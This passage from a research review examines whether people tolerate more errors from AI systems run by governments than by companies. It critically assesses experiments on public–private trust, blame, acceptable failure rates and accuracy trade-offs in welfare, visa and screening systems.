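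Other experiments suggest that prior beliefs can distort people's understanding of the numbers. In a Danish experiment that Meier and colleagues describe, Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew gave people figures on surgical complications at hospitals and exam results at schools. People interpreted the figures more accurately when the correct answer fitted their beliefs about the public sector. *Interpreting performance information* (Brogaard, Madsen and Petersen, 2024) extended the design to nursing homes and refuse collection in two nationally representative experiments, each with about 3,000 people. It again found that a preference for one sector affected how people read the data. In the United States, *United in States of Dissatisfaction* reports that people who received only ambiguous information about a service's quality relied on their beliefs about government. Both their party and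 their views on whether government is incompetent and wasteful mattered.

A complication rate is a failure rate, so this is a problem for the ideal experiment in the first section. Two claimants who both read "2 wrongful rejections per 100 valid claims" may disagree about how good that is, even if they both remember the number. Star ratings seem less open to this kind of disagreement, since Democrats and Republicans responded to them similarly, as did people who preferred public provision and people who preferred private provision. Telling respondents how often human reviewers make the same mistake might help them interpret a failure rate more consistently, because it gives everyone the same point of comparison.

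### Ambulances and buses

Whether people judge public and private providers differently can depend as much on the service as on the country. Dutch respondents judged a badly ranked public transport provider more harshly if it was public than if it was private, even when they preferred public provision. For ambulances, people who preferred public provision were more lenient towards a badly ranked public service than a private one. For public-order services, they judged the two about equally.

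The researchers held four focus groups, with 17 participants, to find out why. Participants saw ambulances and public order as core public tasks, and worried that a company's financial interests would conflict with patients' care. They minded much less who ran the buses. Some had reasons for being stricter with public bodies in general: they had paid for the service through their taxes, expected it simply to work, and had nowhere else to go if it did not. The last reason is Starr's point about risks people cannot avoid. The groups were too small to show how common these reasons are, and participants were younger than the Dutch population and disproportionately from the public sector. Still, the discussions show how one person could have some reasons to be stricter with companies and others to be stricter with public bodies.

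Handling disability claims is probably a core public task, like running ambulances. That would favour the agency, while the lack of an alternative would count against it. The existing experiments offer little guidance on which effect is stronger. Most of them concern health care or the post, as *Examining attitudes toward public participation across sectors* (Amirkhanyan, 2024) points out, and people receive benefits under different conditions from those in which they buy stamps.

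### Contracting out and blame

Governments often pay a company to run a public service. Political scientists have long suspected that politicians do this partly to escape blame. James, Jilke and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 people in England in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016). Participants saw photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town whose elected politicians paid for repairs out of taxes. One group then read that the politicians managed the repairs themselves, another that a unit inside the local government did, and a third that a private company did under contract. A fourth group read nothing about who managed the repairs.

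On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame of the politicians was 80.6 when they managed the repairs, 77.9 when a company did, 76.4 when the internal unit did and 75.4 when participants had no information. The 4.2-point reduction from using the internal unit was statistically significant, while the 2.7-point reduction from using a company was not. James and colleagues concluded that politicians can reduce blame by delegating within government but not by contracting out. However, they acknowledge in a note that the two reductions did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that hiring a company is worse for politicians than using the internal unit.

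Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, found that contracting out did reduce blame of politicians, contrary to the original null finding. Their 3,600 participants came from the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and the effect was typically weaker in the two Asian samples. The replication deserves more weight than the original study because it had more than three times as many participants.

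Both studies measured blame of the politicians who pay for a service, so we cannot tell from them whether people blame a company more or less than a public body for the same broken street. Someone who stops blaming the mayor may blame the contractor instead, or nobody.

Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, compared how people judge a politician and the body that does the work, both of them public. They told 2,277 Germans that satisfaction with street cleanliness had risen or fallen. Respondents held the municipal service unit highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible, but more responsible for improvement than for decline. For both the unit and the mayor, respondents were more willing to support sanctions for decline than rewards for improvement, and judgments of responsibility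 predicted support for sanctions better than support for rewards. If people treat AI systems similarly, an operator will gain less public credit from halving its system's error rate than it loses from doubling it.

When organisations from different sectors provide a service together, people may also blame the wrong party. *Decoding blame and accountability* reports a survey experiment on such hybrid arrangements. After a failure, people tended to blame the higher levels of the arrangement as well as the front-line organisation, and explaining each organisation's role did not correct mistakes that came from prejudice. Earlier research that Meier and colleagues cite found that dissatisfied people often mistake private providers for public ones. If a WISeR contractor refuses a patient's request, she might therefore blame Medicare, whether or not she knows that the contractor exists.

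### From hospitals and streets to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that, when people had clear information about performance, the operator usually changed their ratings by a small fraction of what performance did. Researchers who state a failure rate in an AI experiment should therefore expect the operator to have a small average effect, and they need a large sample and a description that makes the operator hard to miss. The direction of the effect is also likely to depend on the task. People may react to an AI system that dispatches ambulances more as they do to an ambulance service than as they do to an AI system that plans bus routes.

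The measures of performance transfer less well to AI risk. Readers know that a provider is bad if it ranks 83rd out of 100 or gets two stars out of five, but they have to decide for themselves whether a 2% failure rate is tolerable.

AI may also change the stereotypes. People criticize public hospitals partly for slow staff and cumbersome procedures. If the agency and the insurer run identical software, the quality of their staff should affect the error rate less, which would help the agency. People would still suspect the insurer's motives. However, they might doubt that a public agency can maintain complicated software.

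The failures in these experiments were also local, such as one town's bad roads or one nursing home's two-star rating. A national AI system could make the same mistake in every district at once, so people's tolerance of a poor local ambulance service is a weak guide to how they would judge a government or company running such a system.

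## Experiments that change only who runs the AI

A few researchers have extended the comparison between public and private providers to AI. They describe an AI system, or an institution that uses one, vary who is responsible, and measure support or trust. Most do not give a failure rate, so they cannot show how many more errors people would tolerate from one operator than from the other.

### Six uses of AI in India

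The most direct comparison comes from India, where researchers surveyed 108 students at a leading technology institute and 84 at a leading law institute. Each student read about six AI tools that might be introduced across the country:

- facial recognition to prevent thefts at cash machines
- facial recognition to catch people travelling on the metro without a ticket
- software that detects skin cancer
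- a large language model that assists judges
- a risk assessment tool for bail decisions
- a filter that removes hate speech for internet service providers

The researchers randomly assigned 98 students to read that the public sector provided all six AI tools and 94 to read that the private sector did. Each description was 130 to 180 words long and covered a social problem, the AI tool meant to address it, and the tool's possible benefits and risks. Students rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support) and could write down their reasons. They filled in paper questionnaires in a lecture hall while staff made sure that nobody conferred. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers put a description of a non-AI technology between each pair of AI tools.

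The researchers then estimated an equation of this form for each tool, using both groups of students together:

rating = α + τ × private + λ × law + controls

Here τ is the change in support when the private sector provides the tool, and λ is the difference between law and technology students. The controls include religion, caste and gender. The estimate of τ was negative and statistically significant at the 5% level for every tool except the hate speech filter, so students generally supported a tool less when the private sector provided it.

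Law students were also less supportive of AI regardless of who provided it, and the difference was clear for four of the six tools. Their average ratings fell below the neutral score of 3 for every tool except cancer detection, while technology students averaged 3 or more for every tool outside the courts. Law students who preferred the public version of a tool therefore often just opposed it less strongly than the private one. For example, a student who rates a public bail tool 2 and a private one 1 prefers the public tool but opposes both.

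### Changing the developer and changing the operator

For the cash machines, the metro and cancer detection, the private sector built and ran the tool in one version, and the public sector did both in the other. For the other three tools, only the developer changed. A public court used the judges' assistant and the bail tool in both versions, because readers would not have believed in a private high court. Private internet providers used the hate speech filter in both versions, because about 97% of Indian internet users subscribe to a private provider.

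So none of the six comparisons changes only the operator. A student who gave the private cancer tool a low rating may have distrusted the company's software, its treatment of patients, or both. For the two court tools, students preferred publicly built software even though a public court would use it either way, which suggests that the developer matters by itself. But subtracting that effect from the effect for cancer detection would not isolate the operator's effect, because the uses differ in many other ways. To separate the effects of developer and operator, an experiment would need four versions of the same tool, including one in which a public hospital runs a company's software and one in which a private hospital runs the state's.

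Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* describes similar evidence from Britain that the developer matters. In research with the public, worries about technology companies' power, profits and motives affected people's views of AI, including AI in public services. If so, an agency that buys its software from a company, such as Medicare in its WISeR pilot, may lose part of any advantage it has with the public.

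### How much 192 students can show

The researchers chose their sample size to estimate the opinion of a whole student body to within about 8 percentage points, not to detect a difference between two groups. With 94 students in one group and 98 in the other, a difference has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, or slightly less once the analysis allows for students' backgrounds. In the American nursing home experiment, the preference for nonprofit over for-profit homes was at most 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment on 192 people would usually miss an effect that small and would overestimate its size when it did detect it, so the direction of the Indian result is more reliable than its size.

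Taken alone, the law students leaned towards public provision for five of the six tools, but only one of those five differences was significant. With 40 law students in one group and 44 in the other, a difference had to reach about 0.43 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations for every tool, the researchers would detect it only about 28% of the time, so they should expect one or two significant results out of five. The law students may well have shared the technology students' preference.

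The six tools make up one experiment rather than six, because the researchers assigned each student to a sector only once. If the private group happened to contain more people who dislike AI, its ratings would be lower for all six tools. The two groups were similar on the characteristics the researchers recorded, which makes such an imbalance less likely but does not rule it out.

Every student also read the descriptions in the same order. Students in the private group had already read about five other private tools when they reached the last one, so their answer reflects the whole series and not just that tool. Their reaction could have been stronger if they had grown more suspicious, or weaker if they had stopped noticing the label. The comparison between the public and private groups is still fair, because both read the tools in the same order. Comparisons between tools are less reliable.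 Cancer detection was the most popular, for example, but its position may have contributed to that.

The students also did not rate any version of these services without AI. They might object just as much to a private company that checks metro tickets with human inspectors. If so, the result would reflect a dislike of privatisation that has little to do with AI. It would still be an operator effect, but it would give no reason to expect one for AI systems in markets where private provision is normal.

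The students were volunteers, and most were urban, upper-class and highly educated. International surveys have also found that people in India have more confidence in their government's use of AI than people in Western countries have in theirs. The researchers go well beyond their evidence when they suggest that the Indian government's expansion of facial recognition is unlikely to provoke a popular backlash. Only a few students from religious minorities explained their ratings of facial recognition, but all of them opposed it, and one pointed out that the police already treat minorities as criminals more often than they do other people. People with that experience may judge the state more strictly than the average student does.

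### From support to an acceptable failure rate

The Indian result suggests that D is positive, meaning that the typical student would accept a higher failure rate from the public sector. It gives no idea of how much higher. To find out, one would also need to know how quickly support falls as errors become more common. If each extra percentage point of failure lowers support by β points, and lowers it equally for both sectors, then

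D ≈ −τ / β

As an invented example, suppose private provision lowers support by 0.3 points (τ = −0.3). If each extra percentage point of failure lowers support by 0.1 points, the limit is 3 percentage points higher for the public sector. If each lowers it by 0.5 points, the limit is only 0.6 percentage points higher. The experiment estimated τ for each tool but could not estimate β, the effect of the failure rate on support, because nobody read about a better or worse version of the same tool.

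The formula also assumes that students imagined the same failure rate for both sectors, but they may not have, because the descriptions mentioned risks without giving numbers.

### What the students wrote

The students' comments partly show what they associated with the two labels. Law students wrote 259 comments, about three each, and technology students wrote 127, just over one each.

The main objections to private provision were about profit, privacy and unequal access. One student wrote that public transport's "main goal should not be the generation of revenue and profits". Another expected private hospitals to charge enormous sums for AI cancer screening and so widen the gap between rich and poor. Others worried that companies would sell people's data or charge different customers different prices. The researchers concluded that the preference for public provision came more from unease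 about companies than from enthusiasm for the state.

These objections concern companies' motives and who would benefit from their tools, not how often the tools would make mistakes. They fit the stereotype of the greedy company and Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher's distinction between trust and confidence, since people can doubt an operator's values without doubting its software. These comments make it less likely that the whole effect came from a belief that companies' tools fail more often. However, students chose whether to comment, and people do not always know why they prefer something.

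The comment about hospital fees raises a problem of information equivalence. The student who wrote it seems to have imagined an expensive private service, while students in the public group may have imagined a cheap or free one. Someone who thinks both tools miss the same number of cancers could prefer the public one because more people could afford it. Giving the same price in both descriptions might have removed this part of the preference.

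The public label also raised concerns among law students, who repeatedly mentioned state surveillance and free speech, especially in connection with the hate speech filter. One expressed "mistrust in the Govt." over selectively silencing people. Law students supported the filter more when a private company built it, a difference the researchers describe as significant. Technology students leaned the other way.

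Who builds or runs a filter can change how people interpret its errors. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2 of every 100 lawful posts. If a company built it, a reader may take the removals for ordinary mistakes. If the government built it, she may suspect that it was meant to remove posts criticising the government. She then no longer believes that the errors are random, and the harm includes censorship, even though the stated failure rate is the same. A preference for public provision in health care is therefore a poor guide to how people will judge AI systems that control what they can say or read.

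### Trust in American institutions that use AI

Evidence from the United States is less favourable to the public sector. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution "to do what is best for society". Each person answered one question on a scale from 1 to 7, for example about American companies or about "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The survey ran in four waves between July 2020 and April 2021, and 730 to 873 people answered each question below.

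| Institution | Trust without mention of AI | Trust when it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust in every institution except government agencies, where it produced a small but statistically significant rise. Without any mention of AI, people trusted companies 0.71 points more than agencies. Mentioning AI narrowed that gap by about 0.6 points, mainly because trust in companies fell. Among institutions that use AI, companies still scored slightly higher than agencies, 3.34 to 3.24, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance with samples of this size, so these results don't show that Americans would rather have the government use AI.

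A government might therefore lose less trust than a company by adopting AI and still be trusted no more than the company when both use it. The level of trust is more relevant than the change when deciding who should run a system.

Collins and Jones suggest that agencies gained because Americans trust government even less than they trust AI. If people simply average their trust in the institution with their trust in AI, the most trusted institutions should lose the most. Police precincts fit this pattern, since they started highest and fell furthest, but hospitals started well above companies and lost slightly less. The longer question may also have made people think of different organisations. "American companies" might suggest a local employer, whereas companies that use AI might suggest a few technology giants, especially in 2020. An agency that uses AI might sound more capable than government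 in general.

Implicit bias training for workers lowered trust in companies by 0.47 points, slightly more than AI did, so part of AI's effect may be a reaction to hearing about any controversial practice. The survey had no questions about agencies or hospitals that use tools other than AI. Agencies might have gained just as much trust from smartphone apps.

These answers are also about leaders' intentions towards society, and the questions named no task or risk. Someone could distrust the head of a federal agency and still want that agency, not an insurer, to run the software that decides her disability claim. The result for India's students came from specific uses, which may be one reason the preference for the public sector was clearer there.

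### Sheriffs and the FBI

The American figures also vary a great deal within the public sector. Among institutions that use AI, police precincts scored about half a point higher than government agencies, several times the gap between agencies and companies. Hospitals scored higher still, but American hospitals can be public or private. The result of a study that compares "the government" with "a company" may therefore depend on which part of government people imagine.

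Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested whether the operator matters by comparing two public agencies. In late 2021 and early 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that either their local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. Everyone read that critics thought such tools might make errors and violate privacy. Half also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

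Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, so people leaned slightly against both. Respondents were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it.

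Studies of public and private operators can reach different results depending on whether they measure trust or support. Measuring only trust would show a clear preference for the sheriff, while measuring only support might show almost none. Support is the closer guide to an acceptable failure rate, because that rate is a limit on what people will accept. This suggests that a sizeable difference in trust could go with only a small difference in the errors people would accept.

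The preference for the sheriff also varied by party. Trust was 0.64 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI among Republicans and 0.58 points higher among strong Republicans, but 0.09 points lower among strong Democrats. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so respondents may have preferred an operator that seemed to share their politics, as the value-similarity theory predicts. Schiff and colleagues attribute the average preference for the sheriff mainly to the sheriff's closeness to the community. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the sheriff differs from the FBI in both respects.

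Telling people that the operator lacked expertise made no detectable difference, which is surprising if people judge an operator partly by how many errors they expect from it. But the warning was mild. It added that the organisation hoped to have the resources in future, so people may have assumed that it would wait until then. Telling people that errors would rise from 2% to 4% would be a much stronger test.

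One control in the main analysis was general support for the police, which the researchers measured after people had read the description. If reading about the sheriff or the FBI changed that support, adjusting for it could distort the estimates. But the results were similar without any controls, so this is probably not a serious problem.

### Chatbots and facial recognition

Research on chatbots offers less direct evidence. Digital Government Hub's *What we heard* (2025) summarises a Canadian study in which nearly half of respondents preferred a custom government chatbot to AI services from outside companies, such as Google's. The chatbots also differed in design, so respondents may have cared more about having a tool built for government questions than about who ran it.

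*When citizens meet the chatbot* reports vignette experiments in Estonia on chatbots for dealing with government. People's intention to use the chatbots was related to how useful they found them and how much they trusted technology, but not to how much they trusted government. This is some evidence against the idea that trust in the operator makes people accept a chatbot. However, all the chatbots were for public services, and people may care about the operator only when they can compare it with another.

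In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) registered a plan for a more informative experiment on AI assistants. About 5,000 American adults would each make ten choices, and half of them would see a public assistant among the options. Participants could reject every assistant, so the answers would measure acceptance as well as preference. The study would also vary performance and price. It would exclude people with neither experience of AI assistants nor interest in them, so it would not show whether public provision wins over people who reject the technology.

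Surveys about facial recognition usually find more trust in the police than in companies. Horton (2024) reports in *Public wary of private companies using facial recognition data to tackle crime* that 85% of people in Britain were comfortable with police using it to check identities at the border. More than half were concerned about the police and companies sharing biometric data, such as images of faces, to tackle crimes like shoplifting. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in 2019 that people broadly accepted law enforcement using facial recognition, but only 36% trusted technology companies to use it responsibly and 18% trusted advertisers to do so.

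These surveys change the purpose along with the operator. Police use facial recognition to find suspects, while advertisers use it to sell things, and people could object to selling things this way even if a government agency did it. The Indian experiment kept the purpose the same for public and private operators, either preventing theft at cash machines or catching passengers without tickets. Both of its facial recognition results favoured the public sector, which suggests that purpose does not explain the whole gap, at least among those students.

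The table covers the experiments that have results.

| Study | Sample | Use of AI | Operators compared | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian experiment | 192 technology and law students | Facial recognition at cash machines and on the metro; cancer detection | Public or private sector, as both developer and operator | Support | Public preferred for all three |
| Indian experiment | Same students | Judges' assistant; bail tool | None: a public court in both versions, with a public or private developer | Support | Public developer preferred for both |
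| Indian experiment | Same students | Hate speech filter | None: private internet providers in both versions, with a public or private developer | Support | No clear overall preference; law students preferred a private developer |
| Collins and Jones | 1,679 US adults | Unspecified | Government agencies or companies that use AI | Trust in leaders | No clear difference |
| Collins and Jones | 1,577 US adults | Unspecified | Police precincts or companies that use AI | Trust in leaders | Police trusted more |
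| Schiff and colleagues | 4,198 US adults | Crime prediction; review of officers' conduct | Local sheriff or FBI, both public | Trust and support | Sheriff trusted more; little difference in support |

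## How much error people accept and how they weigh it against the operator

The Indian and American experiments that vary who runs an AI system do not tell participants how often it fails. Other studies ask people how many mistakes they would accept, or vary a system's accuracy and measure how much support for it changes. Most of these studies keep the operator the same, but a few also vary who built or owns the system. Those few make it possible to express any dislike of companies as the number of extra errors that would reduce support by the same amount.

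### Asking people for a limit

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked 3,086 people in a representative German household survey about four kinds of prediction: who will fail to pay their debts, which offenders will commit another crime, which job applicants are suitable, and which insurance customers live healthily. For credit scoring, for example, interviewers asked people to imagine 100 insolvent people, estimate how many the system would wrongly rate as solvent, and give the most such mistakes they would accept. Another pair of questions covered the opposite mistake, such as rating solvent people as insolvent. The answers about acceptable mistakes directly measure the failure rate people accept.

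People expected about 20 to 30 errors per 100 cases and accepted only 5 to 7.

Existing systems do much worse than that. The credit questions were about Schufa, a private German credit agency, and the questions about offenders were about COMPAS, a program that US courts use. Rebitschek and colleagues measured accuracy with the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Under their simplifying assumptions, including equal rates of the two kinds of error, each error rate is 1 − AUC. Schufa reports an AUC of 0.81, and COMPAS scored 0.68 in independent research. This gives about 19 errors per 100 for Schufa and 32 for COMPAS.

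Germans therefore live with a credit-scoring system that makes roughly three times as many errors as they say they would accept. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because their estimates of Schufa's accuracy were about right on average, although many individuals were far off. The limits they gave may describe how well they think a good system should perform, and not the point at which they would refuse to deal with it. (Refusing to deal with a credit agency is also difficult for anyone who wants to rent a flat.)

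People who expected more errors also accepted more, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Interviewers always asked about expected errors first, which may have strengthened the link. This could distort a comparison of operators. Suppose a claimant expects a state benefits agency to wrongly reject 30 of every 100 valid claims and a private insurer to wrongly reject 10. She might then say she would accept up to 8 from the agency and 5 from the insurer, because she started from a higher number for the agency. She would seem more lenient towards the state when she actually has a low opinion of it. Asking about acceptable errors first, or telling her that both operators have the same failure rate, would reduce the problem.

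The same error limit can have very different consequences in different tasks. In the German credit data, about 2% of people default within a year. Among 1,000 customers, respondents on average accepted about 58 false alarms among the 979 who would pay and one miss among the 21 who would not. The system would then flag 78 people, about three-quarters of whom would be reliable customers. In the COMPAS data, around 31% of offenders reoffend. If people accept a 6% rate for both kinds of error there, only about 13% of the offenders the system flags would be false alarms. Probably few respondents worked this out before they answered.

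### Why credit and parole do not isolate the operator

People in the survey accepted similar error rates for Schufa, a company, and COMPAS, which serves the courts. If this is read as a comparison between a private operator and a public one, it would suggest that D, the difference between the failure rates people accept from a government and from a company, is close to zero.

But the two cases differ in almost every other way too. A credit error can stop someone from getting a phone contract or a flat, while a parole error can keep someone in prison or lead to another crime. German respondents may have dealt with Schufa for years, but few will ever face an American parole decision. They also answered the credit questions before all the others. Any of these differences could hide an operator effect or make one appear where there is none. For instance, people might be more lenient towards courts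 than companies but stricter about crime than credit, and the two effects could cancel out.

In the other three tasks, Rebitschek and colleagues randomly varied whether a computer program or a human expert made the predictions. They found no consistent difference in the errors people accepted. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from the experts than from the programs, and younger people accepted about four fewer. The same design would have measured D directly if it had compared a public agency's program with a company's program.

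The answers also varied with what people stood to lose. Respondents who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let a hiring algorithm pass unsuitable applicants, a mistake that could benefit them. People with higher incomes accepted slightly fewer credit errors of both kinds.

### How safe a self-driving car has to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) measured how much traffic risk people accept without asking them to name a number. It surveyed 499 people, half of them about human-driven cars and half about self-driving ones. Respondents saw a series of risks, such as one death per so many kilometres driven, and rated each from "never accept" to "fully accept". For each kind of car, the researchers then fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its size. The distance between the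 two curves shows how much safer a self-driving car must be for the same share of people to accept it.

Respondents wanted a computer driver to be four to five times as safe as a human driver, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. The design is close to the ideal experiment on operators, except that it compares a computer with a human driver instead of an agency with an insurer. One weakness is that the study used a convenience sample from Tianjin, China.

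The absolute limits are much harder to believe than the ratio. According to Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?*, the world's traffic death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people is 350 times the risk that half the respondents accepted from self-driving cars. Their limit was therefore about one death per 2 million people. If they allow human drivers four or five times that risk, the current rate is still 70 to 90 times their limit for human driving, yet people continue to use the roads. Whatever makes respondents so strict probably affects their answers about both self-driving cars and human drivers, so it should distort a comparison between the two less than it distorts either limit.

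For rare harms like these, the ratio F(public)/F(private) is more informative than the difference D. Suppose a pedestrian would accept one death per 100 million kilometres from a city's driverless buses but only one per 300 million from a company's. The difference is tiny as a percentage of journeys, but she requires the company to be three times as safe.

In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent ran four studies in China and South Korea and again found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. When participants read about a self-driving car and a human-driven car that were equally safe, they were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving car. Their lower trust in the car, not stronger negative feelings about it, explained the difference. If trust in operators has a similar effect, a distrusted operator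 would have to run a safer system to be accepted equally.

These studies compare machines with people, so the factor of four or five doesn't show whether people judge governments and companies differently. Some of the distrust may be distrust of companies, since people probably associate self-driving cars with firms such as Tesla and human driving with themselves. An experiment could test this by describing driverless buses with the same death rate, run by either a city or a company.

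### Trading accuracy for speed in welfare decisions

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) is the closest match to the disability claims example. It reports three experiments on welfare decisions with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans read that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Participants rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

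Among Americans who answered from their own point of view, getting a decision one week sooner made up for a loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the British experiment, on the Universal Credit benefit, a week made up for 5 points. The difference may have more to do with the length of the normal wait than with nationality. The British participants read that a decision normally took four weeks, so a week cut their wait by a quarter, compared with an eighth for the Americans. In both countries, a 1% shorter wait made up for a loss of about 0.2 points of accuracy. The third experiment, in which Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, produced the same figure.

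Those results may agree less than they seem to, because the percentages in the third experiment were relative. In its materials, a "10% higher chance" of false rejection meant a rise from 30% to 33%, so a 0.2% increase would add only 0.06 percentage points to the failure rate. The wording in the first two experiments, such as "5% more false rejections", is ambiguous. If public servants wrongly reject 30 of every 100 valid claims, "5% more" could mean 31.5 or 35 wrongful rejections. The American participants may therefore have been willing to accept either 2.4 or only about 0.7 extra wrongful rejections per 100 valid claims for a faster decision. A study of operators could avoid this ambiguity by stating errors as counts.

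People receiving benefits were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about 6 points out of 100 in both the United States and Britain. When Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to answer as a claimant would, the non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. Only a fifth of the representative American sample were claimants, so a limit on acceptable error averaged over the whole population would mostly reflect the views of people who do not currently face the errors.

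The government ran the system in every version, so the experiments cannot measure D, but they do show that changing the failure rate can change how people see the operator. British participants said they would lose trust in the government if it adopted an AI program they disliked, and this loss was more closely related to extra errors than to slower decisions. A high failure rate may therefore make people think worse of the agency as well as its system. The same could happen to a company, perhaps to a different degree.

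### Converting a preference into accuracy

The Indian experiment estimated τ, the change in support when the private sector provides a tool, but not β, the support lost with each extra percentage point of failure. An experiment that varies both accuracy and private involvement can estimate τ and β. Dividing the size of τ by β gives the number of percentage points by which the company's failure rate must be lower to win the same support.

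For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019 to choose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing work visas and parking permits. Only the visa descriptions mentioned private companies, and only as developers. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, was the operator in every version.

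| Change to the visa system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Private company, not the Home Office, develops the algorithm | −0.05 |
| University researchers, not the Home Office, develop it | −0.01 |
| 90% of its decisions are correct, not 80% | +0.08 |
| 99% are correct, not 80% | +0.18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −0.09 |
| Each application costs £1,000, not £10 | −0.20 |

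Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% increases the probability by 0.18, or about 0.0095 per point. Private development lowers it by 0.05, which is equivalent to losing about 5.3 points of accuracy (0.05 / 0.0095), or 6.3 points if only the step from 80% to 90% is used. A company's algorithm that is right 95% of the time is therefore about as attractive as one the Home Office developed itself that is right about 90% of the time. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 3 to 7 points from the standard error of the developer coefficient alone.

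Participants also rated how fair each system was. Private development lowered these ratings by 0.03, and 99% accuracy raised them by 0.11, which converts to 5.2 points. The two measures give closely matching results, although both come from the same people looking at the same tables.

People hardly minded university researchers, who are also outside the Home Office, so the penalty seems to apply to companies rather than to everyone outside government. This fits the concern about profit that Indian students expressed in their comments.

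In Horvath and colleagues' study, the lack of an appeal mattered as much to participants as about 9.5 points of accuracy, nearly twice as much as private development. Dong and colleagues found that telling people about a right of appeal to a human official made no detectable difference, even though it increased their belief that they could appeal. The results possibly differ because Horvath and colleagues' participants could compare systems with and without appeals, while each of Dong and colleagues' participants read about only one arrangement. If so, people who see a government and a company side by side in a table may also give the operator more weight than they would in everyday life.

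### What the conversion assumes

The 5-point figure does not carry over directly to the claims system in the running example. If the agency's version fails in 2% of cases, the insurer's would have to fail in minus 3% to be equally attractive, which is impossible, so the straight line cannot continue that far. Horvath and colleagues tested failure rates between 1% and 20%, and people may care more about a fall from 2% to 1%, which halves the risk, than about a fall from 20% to 19%.

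The conversion also assumes that people believe the stated accuracy equally for both developers. If they suspect the company of exaggerating, part of the 5 points reflects a difference in perceived risk.

"Correct" is also vague, and researchers need to specify the type of error to find an acceptable failure rate. A visa system can wrongly refuse or wrongly admit an applicant, and the descriptions did not say which error was more common. British participants would not normally need a visa to work in Britain, so some may have worried more about wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals.

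How much people value accuracy also depends on the task. In the parking version where officials had a lot of discretion, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% increased a system's probability of being chosen by only 0.11. If people disliked private development just as much there, the same 0.05 drop in probability would convert to nearly 9 percentage points of accuracy. A large conversion figure can therefore mean that people care a lot about a company developing the system or that they care little about accuracy.

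Finally, because respondents had to choose a system, the conversion gives only the accuracy gap that makes two systems equally attractive. That gap equals D only if people require the same level of attractiveness from both systems before they find them acceptable. They might require more from the state's system because they cannot opt out of it.

### A health department and two kinds of company

A second experiment shows how much people's judgments depend on which company they imagine. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, all but one of them women, to choose between ways of using AI in the national screening programme. The options varied in who owned the algorithm, a feature the researchers called "sovereignty". The owner was an international company, an Australian company or the Australian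 Department of Health, and only the companies used the algorithm for profit.

The feature therefore combines public ownership, the profit motive and nationality. It also concerns the owner, while the public screening programme remains the operator.

The statistical model gives each feature of an option a weight, and people are more likely to choose an option whose weights add up to a higher total. Compared with the Department, the Australian company had a weight of −0.286 and the international company −0.840. The options described the AI as more accurate than 75%, 85%, 95% or all radiologists, and each percentage point on this scale added 0.022 to the total. Having the Australian company run the system instead of the Department therefore lowered the total by as much as a drop of about 13 percentage points in accuracy on this scale, and having the international company run it by as much as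 a drop of about 38.

The comparison between the Department and the Australian company is closer to a public–private contrast than the one with the international company, because nationality stays the same. It still can't separate a dislike of private ownership from a dislike of profit, because the study included no nonprofit company. The two companies differ by 0.554, about two-thirds of the gap between the Department and the international company, so the 38 points mostly reflect a preference for Australian operators rather than an objection to private ownership.

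The 38 points also exceed the 25-point range that participants saw. The scale measures the percentage of radiologists the AI beats, not how often it fails. If most radiologists perform about equally well, an AI that beats 95% of them may find only a few more cancers than one that beats 75%. The 13 points here and the 5 points in Britain are in different units, so they do not show that Australians dislike private involvement more than Britons do.

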